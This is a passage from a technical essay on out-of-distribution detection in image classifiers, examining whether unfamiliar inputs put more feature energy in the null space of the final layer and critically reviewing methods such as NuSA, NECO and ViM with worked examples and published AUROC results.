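The converse is false, since training features can vary along a null direction, as the earlier example of lighting suggested. At a stationary point, $Wv = 0$ requires only that $\mathbb{E}[(y - p)(h \cdot v)] = 0$, which holds whenever the position along $v$ is unrelated to the network's errors. Suppose the training features are $(1, 10)$, $(1, -10)$, $(-1, 10)$ and $(-1, -10)$ in equal numbers, where the first entry determines the class and the second records the lighting. By symmetry, the trained $W$ gives the lighting zero weight. Familiar features then have a row share of $1/101$,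 or about 1%. An unfamiliar picture in moderate light with the feature $(0.5, 2)$ has a row share of about 6%, so its null share is lower than that of every training image. The argument therefore also needs the premise that familiar features vary little in the null space.

### Familiar features under neural collapse

Neural collapse would provide that premise. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine two parts of it: features shrink to their class means $\mu_c$, and each row of $W$ lines up with its class mean as measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$. It follows that for a training image of class $c$

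$$h - \mu_G \;\to\; \frac{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|}{\|w_c\|}\, w_c$$

The right-hand side is a multiple of a row, so a centred familiar feature ends up entirely in the row space.

This is not true of the feature before centring. *EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the shifted origin $o = -W^{+}b$ and derives that, under collapse, $\mu_G - o$ is approximately orthogonal to the subspace of the centred features. Under complete collapse that subspace is the row space, so $\mu_G - o$ lies in the null space. All familiar features then have the same null component, which may be long. If the class means are at distance $\alpha$ from $\mu_G$, and $\mu_G$ is at distance $m$ from $o$, the row share measured from $o$ is $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2 + m^2)$. When $\alpha = m$, this share is only 50%, even under complete collapse.

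The choice of origin affects detection performance in practice. Zhang and colleagues measure the angle between a feature and a principal subspace of the training features, and add the entropy of the class probabilities. Over three ImageNet networks and four OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 92.71% with $o$ as the origin and 90.35% with $\mu_G$. They explain that the offset $\mu_G - o$ moves familiar features farther from the origin and so reduces their angle to the subspace. The offset has this effect if the principal subspace contains it. Under collapse, the row space does not contain the offset, so it would make familiar inputs look less familiar under a score based on $W$.

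Liu and Qin tested the alignment on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. They computed the cosine between each centred feature and the row of its predicted class. The average cosine was higher for the familiar images throughout training, so the pattern evidently doesn't require complete collapse. By epoch 50 their detector, which combines closeness to the row with the length of the feature, had an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for the maximum softmax probability.

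A cosine of $\kappa$ with one row guarantees a row share of at least $\kappa^2$ for the centred feature, so high cosines are good evidence that familiar inputs have a large row share. Low cosines are much weaker evidence that unfamiliar inputs have a small one, because a feature can lie wholly in the row space without being closely aligned with any single row. With ten classes under complete collapse, for example, the sum of two equally long rows has a cosine of only $2/3$ with each of them. A picture that resembles two classes might have such a feature.

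### Are unfamiliar features orthogonal to the class means?

Ben Ammar and colleagues propose a hypothesis about the unfamiliar side. As training proceeds, they suggest, the mean $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ of the unfamiliar features becomes orthogonal to the mean of every familiar class:

$$\frac{\mu_c \cdot \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|} \to 0 \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Under complete collapse, each row of $W$ is a combination of class means, so $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ would lie in the null space if it were exactly orthogonal to every class mean.

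Their score, NECO, measures how much of a feature lies in the leading principal directions of the training features. With those directions as the orthonormal columns of a matrix $P$, the form given in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the score is

$$\text{NECO}(h) = \frac{\|P^{\top}h\|}{\|h\|}$$

On vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues also multiply the score by the largest logit.

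To test the hypothesis, they trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average absolute cosine between the class means and the means of two OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This average settled at low values, much lower for the ViT than for the ResNet. In a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, it began at 0.2 or less and fell only slightly during fine-tuning.

Low cosines can occur by chance, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so a ViT result near zero could mean only that the OOD means are unrelated to the class means. The same result would be more informative for ResNet-18, because its features have no negative entries and even unrelated vectors of this kind can have a high cosine. For example, two long vectors whose entries are absolute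 values of independent normal random numbers have a cosine of about 0.64.

A mean can also be orthogonal to the classes when the individual features are not. If half of the unfamiliar features are $(10, 1)$ and half are $(-10, 1)$, and the row space is the first axis, then their mean $(0, 1)$ lies in the null space while each feature has a row share of 99%. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their result about the mean does not hold for every input. They cite plots in which OOD images gather near the origin, but the plots show only the first two principal components. They also find that unfamiliar features scatter widely within their own classes relative to the distances between those classes, and they interpret this as a single OOD cluster. But wide scatter around a mean makes the mean a poorer guide to any single feature.

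Their theorem is that collapse and orthogonality together give $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ a score of zero. The proof relies on a lemma that projection onto principal directions preserves right angles, which is false when the projection drops dimensions. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but both project to 1 on the first axis. The conclusion still holds if the retained directions have the same span as the class means, because a vector orthogonal to all the means has no component in that span.

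The measured AUROCs of NECO on ResNet-18 are better than those of the energy score in three of four comparisons:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Directions kept | NECO | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 130 | 86.61% | 85.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 250 | 95.92% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 70.26% | 75.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 470 | 88.57% | 76.40% |

Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each OOD dataset, using the FPR95 on that dataset, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They report that performance is fairly stable once the number exceeds a threshold.

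With ten classes, the row space has at most ten dimensions, so a 130-dimensional subspace must share at least 120 dimensions with the null space of $W$. NECO treats energy in those shared dimensions as a sign of familiarity. Its success on this network therefore shows that familiar features are concentrated in some subspace, much of which the classifier ignores, but it can't show that they avoid the null space of $W$.

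On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, NECO's principal-subspace share alone had an average AUROC of 91.51%, below the energy score's 93.45%. Including the largest logit raised NECO's average to 94.05%.

### How large a share would chance give?

An input can have most of its energy in the null space just because the null space is large. Suppose a feature is equally likely to point in any direction. By symmetry, each of the $d$ perpendicular axes receives an expected $1/d$ of its energy. If $W$ has rank $C$, the row space contains $C$ such axes, so

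$$\mathbb{E}[\text{row share}] = \frac{C}{d}$$

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet this is $1{,}000/2{,}048$, or 49%, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it is $10/512$, or 2%. The standard deviations are only 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points, so individual features would rarely be far from these values.

A null share above one half therefore doesn't show that an input is unusual. On the CIFAR-10 network, a familiar feature with a row share of 30% has 70% of its energy in the null space, yet its row share is 15 times what chance would give. An unfamiliar feature with a row share of 10% is still at five times the chance level. The claim that unfamiliar inputs put more of their energy in the null space is meaningful only as a comparison with familiar inputs on the same network.

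For networks with non-negative features, even $C/d$ may be the wrong baseline, because such features have a preferred direction. If the entries are independent absolute values of normal random numbers, about 64% of the energy lies along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. On ResNet-18 with ten classes, the expected row share could then be anywhere from about 1% to 64%, depending on how much of that direction lies in the row space. Centring the features removes most of this effect, and measuring familiar images on the same network makes a theoretical baseline unnecessary.

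### When unfamiliar features are shorter

The share of energy in the null space can also rise when the amount there falls. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on logits respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An image of a new class activates the learned features less strongly, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Liu and Qin offer a geometric explanation for the shorter length. Training separates the classes, which requires familiar features to lie far from the origin, but nothing pushes unfamiliar features outwards.

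Suppose a familiar input's feature has a row component of length 10 and a null component of length 3, while an unfamiliar input's has lengths of 3 and 2. The null component's share of the energy rises from 8% to 31%, but its energy falls from 9 to 4. A detector that uses the share would rank the two inputs correctly, but one that uses the null component's length would rank them in the wrong order. Evidence that unfamiliar inputs have a larger null share is therefore not evidence that they have a longer null component, or vice versa. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* overlooks this when it cites the residual of Wang and colleagues, which is a length, alongside NECO, which is a ratio.

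Under this hypothesis, the null share could rise without any change in the null component, which would be more awkward for null space methods. If the null component had length 3 for both inputs, the null share would still rise from 8% to 50%, but all the evidence would come from the shorter row component, which the logits already reflect.

A test that ignores length can avoid this difficulty. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each image's null component and the most similar null components from a sample of training images. The average AUROC was 92.20% on far-OOD datasets and 66.43% on near-OOD datasets. Differences in length can't produce these results, so the null component contains evidence of its own, at least about far-OOD inputs. But cosine similarity only compares directions within the null space, so these results don't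 establish whether unfamiliar inputs put more energy there.

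## How does null space analysis turn the hidden part into a score?

A detector compares a single number with its threshold, so it has to boil the row and null components of a feature down to one value. In null space analysis (NuSA), Cook and colleagues do this by dividing the length of the row component by the length of the whole feature:

$$\text{NuSA}(h) = \frac{\|P_{\text{row}}h\|}{\|h\|} = \cos\theta$$

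Here $\theta$ is the angle between the feature and the row space. The ratio is 1 for a feature in the row space and 0 for one in the null space. It is the square root of the row share from the previous section, so the ratio, the angle and the share rank inputs the same way and give the same AUROC.

No single threshold suits every network, because the ratio expected by chance, about $\sqrt{C/d}$, is 0.70 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.14 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

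To measure the row component, Cook and colleagues use a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix $R$. They speak of decomposing the weight matrix, but in the layout used here the matrix to factor is its transpose, $W^{\top} = QR$. (Factoring a wide $W$ directly gives a $C \times C$ matrix, which can't multiply a feature with $d$ entries.) When the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, the projector becomes

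$$P_{\text{row}} = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W = QR(R^{\top}R)^{-1}R^{\top}Q^{\top} = QQ^{\top}$$

and the length of the row component is simply $\|Q^{\top}h\|$. For the matrix with rows $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, the columns of $Q$ are $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$. The feature $(3, 2, 2)$ has inner products of $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{6}$ with them, whose squares add up to 14, as before. Its ratio is $\sqrt{14/17} = 0.907$, an angle of 24.8 degrees.

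### The training term and its puzzling sign

In its original form NuSA also changes how the network learns. Cook and colleagues add the ratio to the usual training loss $L$, summed over all fully connected layers (layers that multiply their whole input by a weight matrix):

$$L + \lambda \sum_{l} \frac{\|P(W_l)\,x_l\|}{\|x_l\|}$$

The vector $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $P(W_l)$ projects it onto the row space of that layer's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term.

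This term can do something that cross-entropy can't. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the feature lies in the row space, whereas the gradient of the ratio is

$$\nabla_h \cos\theta = \frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}\left(\sin\theta\; u - \cos\theta\; n\right)$$

where $u$ and $n$ are unit vectors along the row and null components. The part along $n$ acts directly on the null component. The ratio also depends on $W_l$, so training can turn the row space itself towards or away from the data.

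The printed loss is puzzling because it pushes training inputs towards the values that the test rejects. Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\lambda$ lowers the ratio of the training inputs and moves them towards the null space. Cook and colleagues say they aim "to maximize the projection of any training data samples into the null space". But their test accepts an input when its ratio is above the threshold and declares it an outlier when the ratio is below.

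This can easily happen in the example where $W$ selects the first two entries. An image of the first class with the feature $(4, 1, 0.5)$ has a cross-entropy of 0.049 and a ratio of 0.993, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss from the final layer is 0.148. Increasing the third entry to 10 makes this familiar image look like an outlier, but it also lowers the total loss to 0.087, because the cross-entropy stays the same and the ratio falls to 0.381.

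Cook and colleagues also write that they aim to push everything except the training classes into the null space. Perhaps they expected the classification loss to keep the row components of those classes long while everything else moved into the null space. The classification loss does favour long row components, but it doesn't penalise long null components, and the extra term acts only on training inputs. A sign error in the printed loss would be a simpler explanation. Subtracting the ratio instead of adding it would raise the ratios of familiar inputs, which is what the test procedure needs.

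Later descriptions fit the corrected sign better, but they don't settle which sign is right. Cook, Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks*, describe NuSA as a way to minimise the information in the null space, the reverse of the aim stated in 2020. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections*, Cook (2025) writes only of "controlling" the size of the null projections relative to the data, without saying whether to increase or decrease it. Anyone reproducing the original method therefore has to choose the sign, and the test procedure makes sense with a minus.

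### The 2020 experiment

Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on features rather than on images. They trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network, on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, removed its output layer, and fed the resulting features into a small fully connected network with 64 inputs, 32 hidden units and two to nine outputs. The small network's hidden layer has a null space of at least 32 dimensions. With five outputs, its output layer has a null space of at least 27 dimensions.

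For each test, some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes served as known classes and the rest as outliers. Cook and colleagues ran all 1,012 splits with two to nine known classes. They based their main comparison on the 252 splits with five known classes and five outliers.

Networks trained with the extra term at $\lambda = 0.1$ had nearly the same average accuracy as networks trained without it. This comparison used only the first 20 splits for each number of known classes, in the order a standard Python function lists them (for nine known classes there are only ten). With five known classes, all 20 splits include aeroplanes, cars and birds, so they aren't a varied sample. Still, the result is plausible, since a network can change its ratios a great deal without changing its logits.

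The outlier-detection experiments compared NuSA with ten detectors from a standard Python toolbox, including the isolation forest, the one-class support vector machine and two kinds of autoencoder. NuSA beat several of them but did worse than three: nearest-neighbour detection, which uses the distance to the closest training points; the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours; and angle-based detection, which uses the angles and distances to other points. All three compare a new input with other data points, while NuSA needs only the weights. The result also bears on the sign puzzle, because beating dedicated detectors would have been hard if the test rejected the wrong end of the scale. In practice, low ratios evidently did go with the unknown classes.

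In one split that Cook and colleagues show in detail, the average scores of known and unknown classes seemed farther apart under NuSA than under the three better methods. But NuSA's two distributions overlapped more because each was more spread out. The distance between averages is also weak evidence here, because Cook and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to run from zero to one, and a few extreme values can squeeze the rest of a method's scores together.

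A bigger problem with the experiment is that the WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes, including those later used as outliers. An encoder trained to distinguish ships from trucks will probably give ships a distinctive feature even if the small network on top was not trained on them. The task was therefore probably easier than detecting a class that is new to the whole system.

The ten competing methods don't include the maximum softmax probability or any other logit-based score, so the experiment can't show whether the null component adds anything to the logits. Cook and colleagues also didn't compare the outlier detection of networks trained with and without the extra term, so the ratio might have worked just as well without it.

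The 2023 paper applies NuSA to a more practical setting, sonar, where a system first finds points of interest and a classifier then sorts targets from known false alarms. NuSA flags objects that are neither. Cook and colleagues report in the abstract that it outperformed similar methods, but they don't name those methods or give the margin there. The University of Florida's notice of Cook's April 2025 dissertation defence also gives unexpected objects in target recognition as an example of the main application. In the dissertation's abstract, Cook adds that the null space holds information that can help people interpret a network, which is a different use from outlier detection.

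### NuSA on a network that is already trained

When people compare NuSA with other scores today, they usually mean a simpler version without the training term. Wang and colleagues apply the ratio to the final layer of a finished classifier, measuring features from the shifted origin $o = -W^{+}b$:

$$\text{NuSA}(h) = \frac{\|P_{\text{row}}(h - o)\|}{\|h - o\|} = \frac{\sqrt{\|h - o\|^2 - \|P_{\text{null}}h\|^2}}{\|h - o\|}$$

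The second form contains $P_{\text{null}}h$ without the shift because $o$ has no null component. A defining property of the pseudoinverse is $W^{+}WW^{+} = W^{+}$, which gives

$$P_{\text{null}}\,o = -(I - W^{+}W)W^{+}b = -(W^{+} - W^{+}WW^{+})b = 0$$

The shift therefore changes the ratio only through the row component, but this can reverse a ranking. Suppose $W$ selects the first two entries and $b = (4, 0)$, so that $o = (-4, 0, 0)$. Before the shift, the feature $(1, 0, 0.5)$ makes an angle of 26.6 degrees with the row space, and $(4, 0, 1.5)$ makes an angle of 20.6 degrees. After the shift, the angles are 5.7 and 10.6 degrees, so the second feature now ranks as less familiar than the first.

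Even a small bias can move the origin far if $W$ responds weakly to some direction, because $W^{+}$ divides by that weak response. With rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01, 0)$ and a bias of $(0, 0.1)$, the origin $o$ moves to $(0, -10, 0)$. The angle for the feature $(4, 1, 3)$ then drops from 36 degrees to 14, although its null component stays the same. It helps to compare the length of $o$ with that of typical features before trusting the ratio.

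The whole procedure is short. The first three steps happen once per network, and the rest happen for every input.

1. Compute $o = -W^{+}b$.
2. Factor $W^{\top} = QR$ and keep $Q$. If the rows of $W$ are dependent, use a singular value decomposition instead and keep only the directions with nonzero singular values.
3. Compute the ratio for a set of held-out familiar inputs and choose the threshold that 95% of them pass.
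4. For a new input, compute $z = h - o$.
5. Divide $\|Q^{\top}z\|$ by $\|z\|$, and reject the input if the result is below the threshold.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the factorisation takes a few billion arithmetic operations, about as many as the network needs for an image or two. Computing $Q^{\top}z$ for each new input then takes about two million multiplications, the same as the final layer. When the rows of $W$ are independent, a shortcut is to compute $Q^{\top}z$ from the logits $\ell$ instead of the feature $z$. Since $\ell = Wz = R^{\top}Q^{\top}z$, solving the triangular system $R^{\top}a = \ell$ gives $a = Q^{\top}z$.

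The shortcut also shows how little of the hidden part the score uses. The logits determine the row component, so the only new information in the ratio is the number $\|h - o\|$, and the score doesn't depend on anything else about the null component.

Formulas copied from later papers may contain errors. Ben Ammar and colleagues, for example, omit the squares in the numerator and print it as $\sqrt{\|h\| - \|P_{\text{null}}h\|}$. This version gives 0.46 for $(4, 1, 0.5)$ and 0.33 for the same feature at twice the length, although both are at the same angle to the row space.

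### Ratio or raw length?

A detector could also use the length of the null component alone, treating inputs with longer null components as less familiar. The table shows this length and the ratio for the two earlier features and a third, much shorter one. $W$ again selects the first two entries, and there is no bias.

| Input | Feature | Null length | Ratio | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $(4, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.993 | 6.9° |
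| Unfamiliar | $(4, 1, 3)$ | 3.0 | 0.809 | 36.0° |
| Unfamiliar, short | $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4)$ | 0.4 | 0.913 | 24.1° |

Both scores separate the first two inputs, but of the two, only the ratio flags the input with the short feature. The familiarity hypothesis predicts short features for unfamiliar images. The energy score would also flag this input, since it is 1.31 here and 4.05 for the familiar input.

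Other scores based on length have a similar weakness. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature is from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the training features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that shrinking OOD features to about half their length made a detector based on this distance accept all of them. Halving a feature also halves its null length, but the ratio stays the same when there is no bias. The experiment is artificial because it shrinks the features directly instead of changing the images. But even without this shrinking, feature length correlated strongly with the Mahalanobis score in three of the four networks the paper examined.

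The drawback of the ratio is that it ignores overall length. The feature $(16, 4, 2)$ is four times the familiar feature and has the same angle, so a detector that uses the ratio accepts it, even though its null length of 2 would have flagged it. Such a detector can also reject a familiar image if the encoder responds to it only faintly. If a blurred photograph keeps its null length of 0.5 while its row component shrinks to $(0.8, 0.2)$, its angle rises from 6.9 to 31.2 degrees, which is larger than the angle of the short unfamiliar feature.

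Some methods put back part of the lost information. Liu and Qin add a multiple of the feature's length to their angle-based score to catch unfamiliar features near the origin. On vision transformers, NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest logit. This would give the three features in the table scores of 3.97, 3.23 and 0.73, so the short one would stand out most. But the oversized feature would score 15.9 and look even more familiar than before. Multiplication also fails if the largest logit is negative, because a higher ratio then lowers the score.

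### Information that NuSA ignores

Neither the ratio nor the null length depends on which class an input resembles. The feature $(2.9, 2.9, 0.5)$ has two equal logits, so the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. Its angle to the row space is 7.0 degrees, almost the same as that of the familiar feature, which the classifier assigns to one class with 95% confidence. NuSA accepts any feature in a wide cone around the entire row space. Liu and Qin's score accepts features in a separate cone around each class's row of $W$, with a wider cone for a longer row, so it can reject a feature that falls between two classes.

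Wang and colleagues call NuSA class-agnostic for this reason. They suggest this is why it does worse on photographs of plants, where small differences between similar classes matter, than on pictures of textures.

The ratio and the null length also ignore the direction of the null component. Both are the same for the features $(4, 1, 3)$ and $(4, 1, -3)$, even if every familiar image has a positive third entry. Larger null spaces have many more directions that these scores can't distinguish. The cosine comparison by Zöngür and colleagues uses the direction, but it requires storing null components from training images.

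The simpler version also ignores the null spaces of earlier fully connected layers, which the original training term included.

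## What do tests on image classifiers show?

Testing whether unfamiliar images have a larger share of their energy in the null space requires comparing them with images of familiar classes that were not used in training. Training fits the encoder and $W$ to the training images, so those images may have smaller null shares than any new image, familiar or not. Suppose the average null share is 10% for training images, 30% for new images of the same classes, and 35% for unfamiliar images. Comparing the unfamiliar images with the training images would show a gap of 25 percentage points, but only 5 of those points would be due to unfamiliarity.

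The experimenter should also report the share and the length of the null component separately, because one can rise while the other falls. The measurements should use the null space of $W$, because results for low-variance PCA directions may not carry over to it.

### The null-space ratio on ImageNet

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ran a test that comes close to meeting these conditions. They computed the NuSA ratio for BiT, whose 2,048 features and 1,000 classes leave a null space of 1,048 dimensions. The familiar images came from ImageNet's validation set, so BiT had not trained on them. The OOD images came from Texture, a collection of pictures of surfaces and patterns. Wang and colleagues removed four of its categories, such as "honeycombed", because these overlapped with ImageNet classes.

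The ratio ranks images by their null share, measured from the shifted origin $o$. Its AUROC was 95.50%, so a random texture had a larger null share than a random familiar image in 95.5% of pairs. The best score computed from logits or probabilities was KL Matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. It reached 86.92%, and the energy score reached 81.09%.

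This directly supports the claim about energy, but only for one network and one kind of image. The ratio did much worse on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs. Wang and colleagues report that the principal-subspace residual beat the ratio on both datasets, and the residual's AUROC on iNaturalist was 76.76%, so the ratio's must have been lower. Every score computed from logits or probabilities did better than both on iNaturalist, and the weakest of these scores, energy, had an AUROC of 84.47%.

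Texture may also be unusually easy to detect as out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues warn that a detector can exploit the narrow theme of such a dataset, so they built a broader one, OpenImage-O. It has 17,632 photographs from a collection gathered without a fixed list of subjects. At least two people checked each photograph against the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, and agreed that it belonged to none of them.

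### The residual as a stand-in

Wang and colleagues give fuller results for the residual, including its average length on each OOD dataset. The table shows these results for BiT. ImageNet-O is the dataset of images picked to fool detectors.

| OOD dataset | Average residual length | Residual AUROC | Energy score AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 8.16 | 97.66% | 81.09% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.57% | 63.59% |
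| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.58% | 84.77% |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.76% | 84.47% |

The residual's AUROC and its average length rank the four comparisons in the same order, as expected, because all four use the same familiar images and an image with a longer residual counts as less familiar. The large gap between textures and the rest is more interesting. Zöngür and colleagues likewise found that directions the classifier hardly uses work especially well for far-OOD images.

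Energy had a higher AUROC than the residual on the two datasets that are neither textures nor deliberately hard. ImageNet-O probably exaggerates the weakness of logit-based scores, if the detectors it was designed to fool relied on class probabilities. The ranking on OpenImage-O depends on the metric, because the residual had a lower AUROC than energy but a better FPR95 (67.85% compared with 73.42%). The two scores provide partly complementary evidence. ViM, which subtracts a scaled residual length from the energy score, had an average AUROC of 90.91% on BiT, compared with 84.14% for the residual and 78.48% for energy.

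These results may not apply to the null space of $W$, because the residual may be a different subspace. With 1,000 principal directions removed, the residual of BiT has 1,048 dimensions, the same number as the null space, but two subspaces of that size in a 2,048-dimensional space can share as few as 48 dimensions.

A better check is whether the residual loses its advantage on networks with no null space. Wang and colleagues tested six networks, and their averages over the four OOD datasets are below. The null-space counts follow from the shapes of the final layers, assuming full rank.

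| Network | Null-space dimensions | AUROC, energy | AUROC, residual | FPR95, energy | FPR95, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG-B3 | 1,560 | 76.38% | 84.19% | 78.99% | 59.00% |
| BiT | 1,048 | 78.48% | 84.14% | 79.68% | 56.23% |
| ResNet-50d | 1,048 | 71.08% | 87.01% | 78.39% | 58.55% |
| Swin-B | 24 | 87.77% | 92.88% | 35.08% | 37.38% |
| ViT-B/16 | none in general | 94.90% | 92.93% | 22.43% | 30.23% |
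| DeiT-B | none in general | 72.80% | 84.15% | 70.14% | 74.13% |

In the FPR95 columns, the residual accepts about 20 to 23 percentage points fewer OOD images than energy on the three networks with large null spaces, and slightly more on the three whose null spaces are tiny or absent. This fits the null-space explanation, but the first three networks are all convolutional and the other three are all transformers, so any other difference between the two families could produce the same pattern.

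The AUROC columns don't show the pattern. DeiT-B's final layer generally has no null space, so its logits determine the whole feature, yet the residual's AUROC is more than 11 points higher than the energy score's. The energy score makes poor use of the information in the logits. So a higher AUROC for the residual doesn't prove that the evidence missed by the energy score was in the null space.

ViT-B/16 is the only network of the six on which energy has the higher average AUROC. Even on Texture, where the residual leads by more than 16 points on BiT, the residual trails energy on ViT-B/16 by 92.21% to 93.39%. The absence of a null space can't be the whole reason, because DeiT-B has a final layer of the same shape. Unlike DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes, before it was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that this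 pretraining helps it with unfamiliar images in general. *GradPCA* (2025) also finds that pretraining is crucial to which detectors succeed. But Swin-B had the same kind of pretraining, and the residual still has the higher AUROC on it, so pretraining doesn't fully explain the result either.

All six networks were trained on ImageNet's varied photographs, so the results may not hold for a network trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans.

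### Familiar images in the null space

Unseen familiar images matter as a baseline because their features may also sit close to the null space. Rezaei and Sabokrou measured this closeness while looking for a way to detect overfitting without access to the training data. They trained eleven versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without data augmentation and dropout, and for different numbers of epochs. For a sample of test images, they then computed two average angles:

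- $\alpha$, the angle between the feature and the row of $W$ for the correct class;
- $\beta$, the angle between the feature and the null space of the other nine rows.

They record $\beta$ as a negative number and use the sum $\alpha + \beta$ as their measure of overfitting.

The null space of nine rows is larger than that of $W$, but perhaps only slightly. Weight decay makes the rows of $W$ nearly sum to zero, so the row for the correct class is almost a combination of the others. If it were exactly one, the sizes of the two angles would add up to at least 90 degrees for every image. In the eleven networks, the averages add up to between 85.9 and 90.4 degrees. The two angles therefore contain nearly the same information, and subtracting one from the other mostly counts it twice.

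Two of the networks make an instructive pair, because both fit their training images almost perfectly:

| Measurement | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Test accuracy | 94.78% | 84.04% |
| Average angle to the null space | 27.28° | 11.55° |
| Accuracy on corrupted test images | 55.13% | 35.67% |

The share of energy outside the null space is the squared sine of the angle to it. From the average angles, that share is roughly 21% in the network that generalises well and 4% in the one that generalises badly. The share expected by chance is $9/512$, or about 2%. A test image can therefore have 96% of its energy in this null space without being unfamiliar in any ordinary sense, and a threshold set on one ResNet-18 could fail completely on another.

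This is weaker evidence that unseen images shift toward the null space. Rezaei and Sabokrou measured the angles only on test images, so the second network's training images may lie just as close to the null space. Comparing training and test images on the same network would show whether they do.

The sum of angles is also an unreliable measure of overfitting for some of the other networks. It is 41.60 for one whose training and test accuracies differ by only 0.25 percentage points, but 32.32 for network 1, where they differ by 5.21 points. The angle to the null space tracks robustness better. Across the eleven networks, accuracy on corrupted images was generally higher when test features were farther from the null space.

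The null component of a familiar image can also carry recognisable content. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, studied this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. For each of five ImageNet classifiers, they fitted a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image features. They then used the map to translate the features of ordinary ImageNet images with and without the null component. Removing the null component doesn't change the logits, so any difference between the two translations comes from the part of the features that the final layer ignores.

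In DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, removing the null component typically changed the angle to a description of the correct class by less than one degree. The changes were larger and more uneven in ResNet-50, especially for porcupines and sports cars. The two networks' rankings of the classes by size of change were not significantly correlated, so the changes probably depend on the network rather than the pictures.

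Yadid and colleagues also added content within the null space. They moved features of sports cars towards the description "an image of a jellyfish" until the translated features had turned by 40 degrees. The angle to that description changed by an average of 12.04 degrees for ResNet-50 and 5.0 degrees for DinoViT.

These angles depend on an imperfect linear map, whose outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real CLIP features in a validation test. The angles also measure differences in meaning, not the size of the null components. But they are evidence against assuming that familiar images have nothing in the null space. In ResNet-50, at least, it contains some of the information that distinguishes a porcupine from other things.

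### Familiar classes under distribution shift

Other experiments keep the classes and change how the images look. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated MNIST digits by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images. They tested a four-layer network on the digits and a ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 images. At several layers, they measured how much of the layer's input $x_l$ lay in the directions to which its weight matrix $W_l$ responds most strongly:

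$$\frac{\|V^{\top}x_l\|^2}{\|x_l\|^2}$$

The orthonormal columns of $V$ are the top right singular vectors of $W_l$. The share of the representations that lay in the span of these columns fell as the rotation or noise increased, so the representations moved away from the directions that the next layer uses.

The measurement is close to the row share but not identical, because $V$ contains only the top directions. Energy that leaves them may end up in the null space or in directions that $W_l$ still responds to weakly.

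Kang and colleagues also found that the output $W_lx_l$ became shorter in the later layers as the shift grew. We can't tell from the falling share and the shorter output whether the null component grew, so a detector based on null length might work on these images or might rank them in the wrong order.

The shorter outputs also help logit-based detectors. As $Wh$ shrinks, the logits approach the bias vector $b$, and the prediction depends less on the input. Kang and colleagues found that predictions then tend towards the best constant guess, the one that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each probability would approach 10%, so the maximum softmax probability would fall, and a detector could use that drop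 to detect the shift.

This trend appeared across eight datasets of images or text and three training losses, but not for adversarial inputs, which people construct to cause mistakes. So a detector that uses only the logits doesn't necessarily miss inputs whose features move out of the row space, because the shrinking row component changes the logits even though the null component doesn't.

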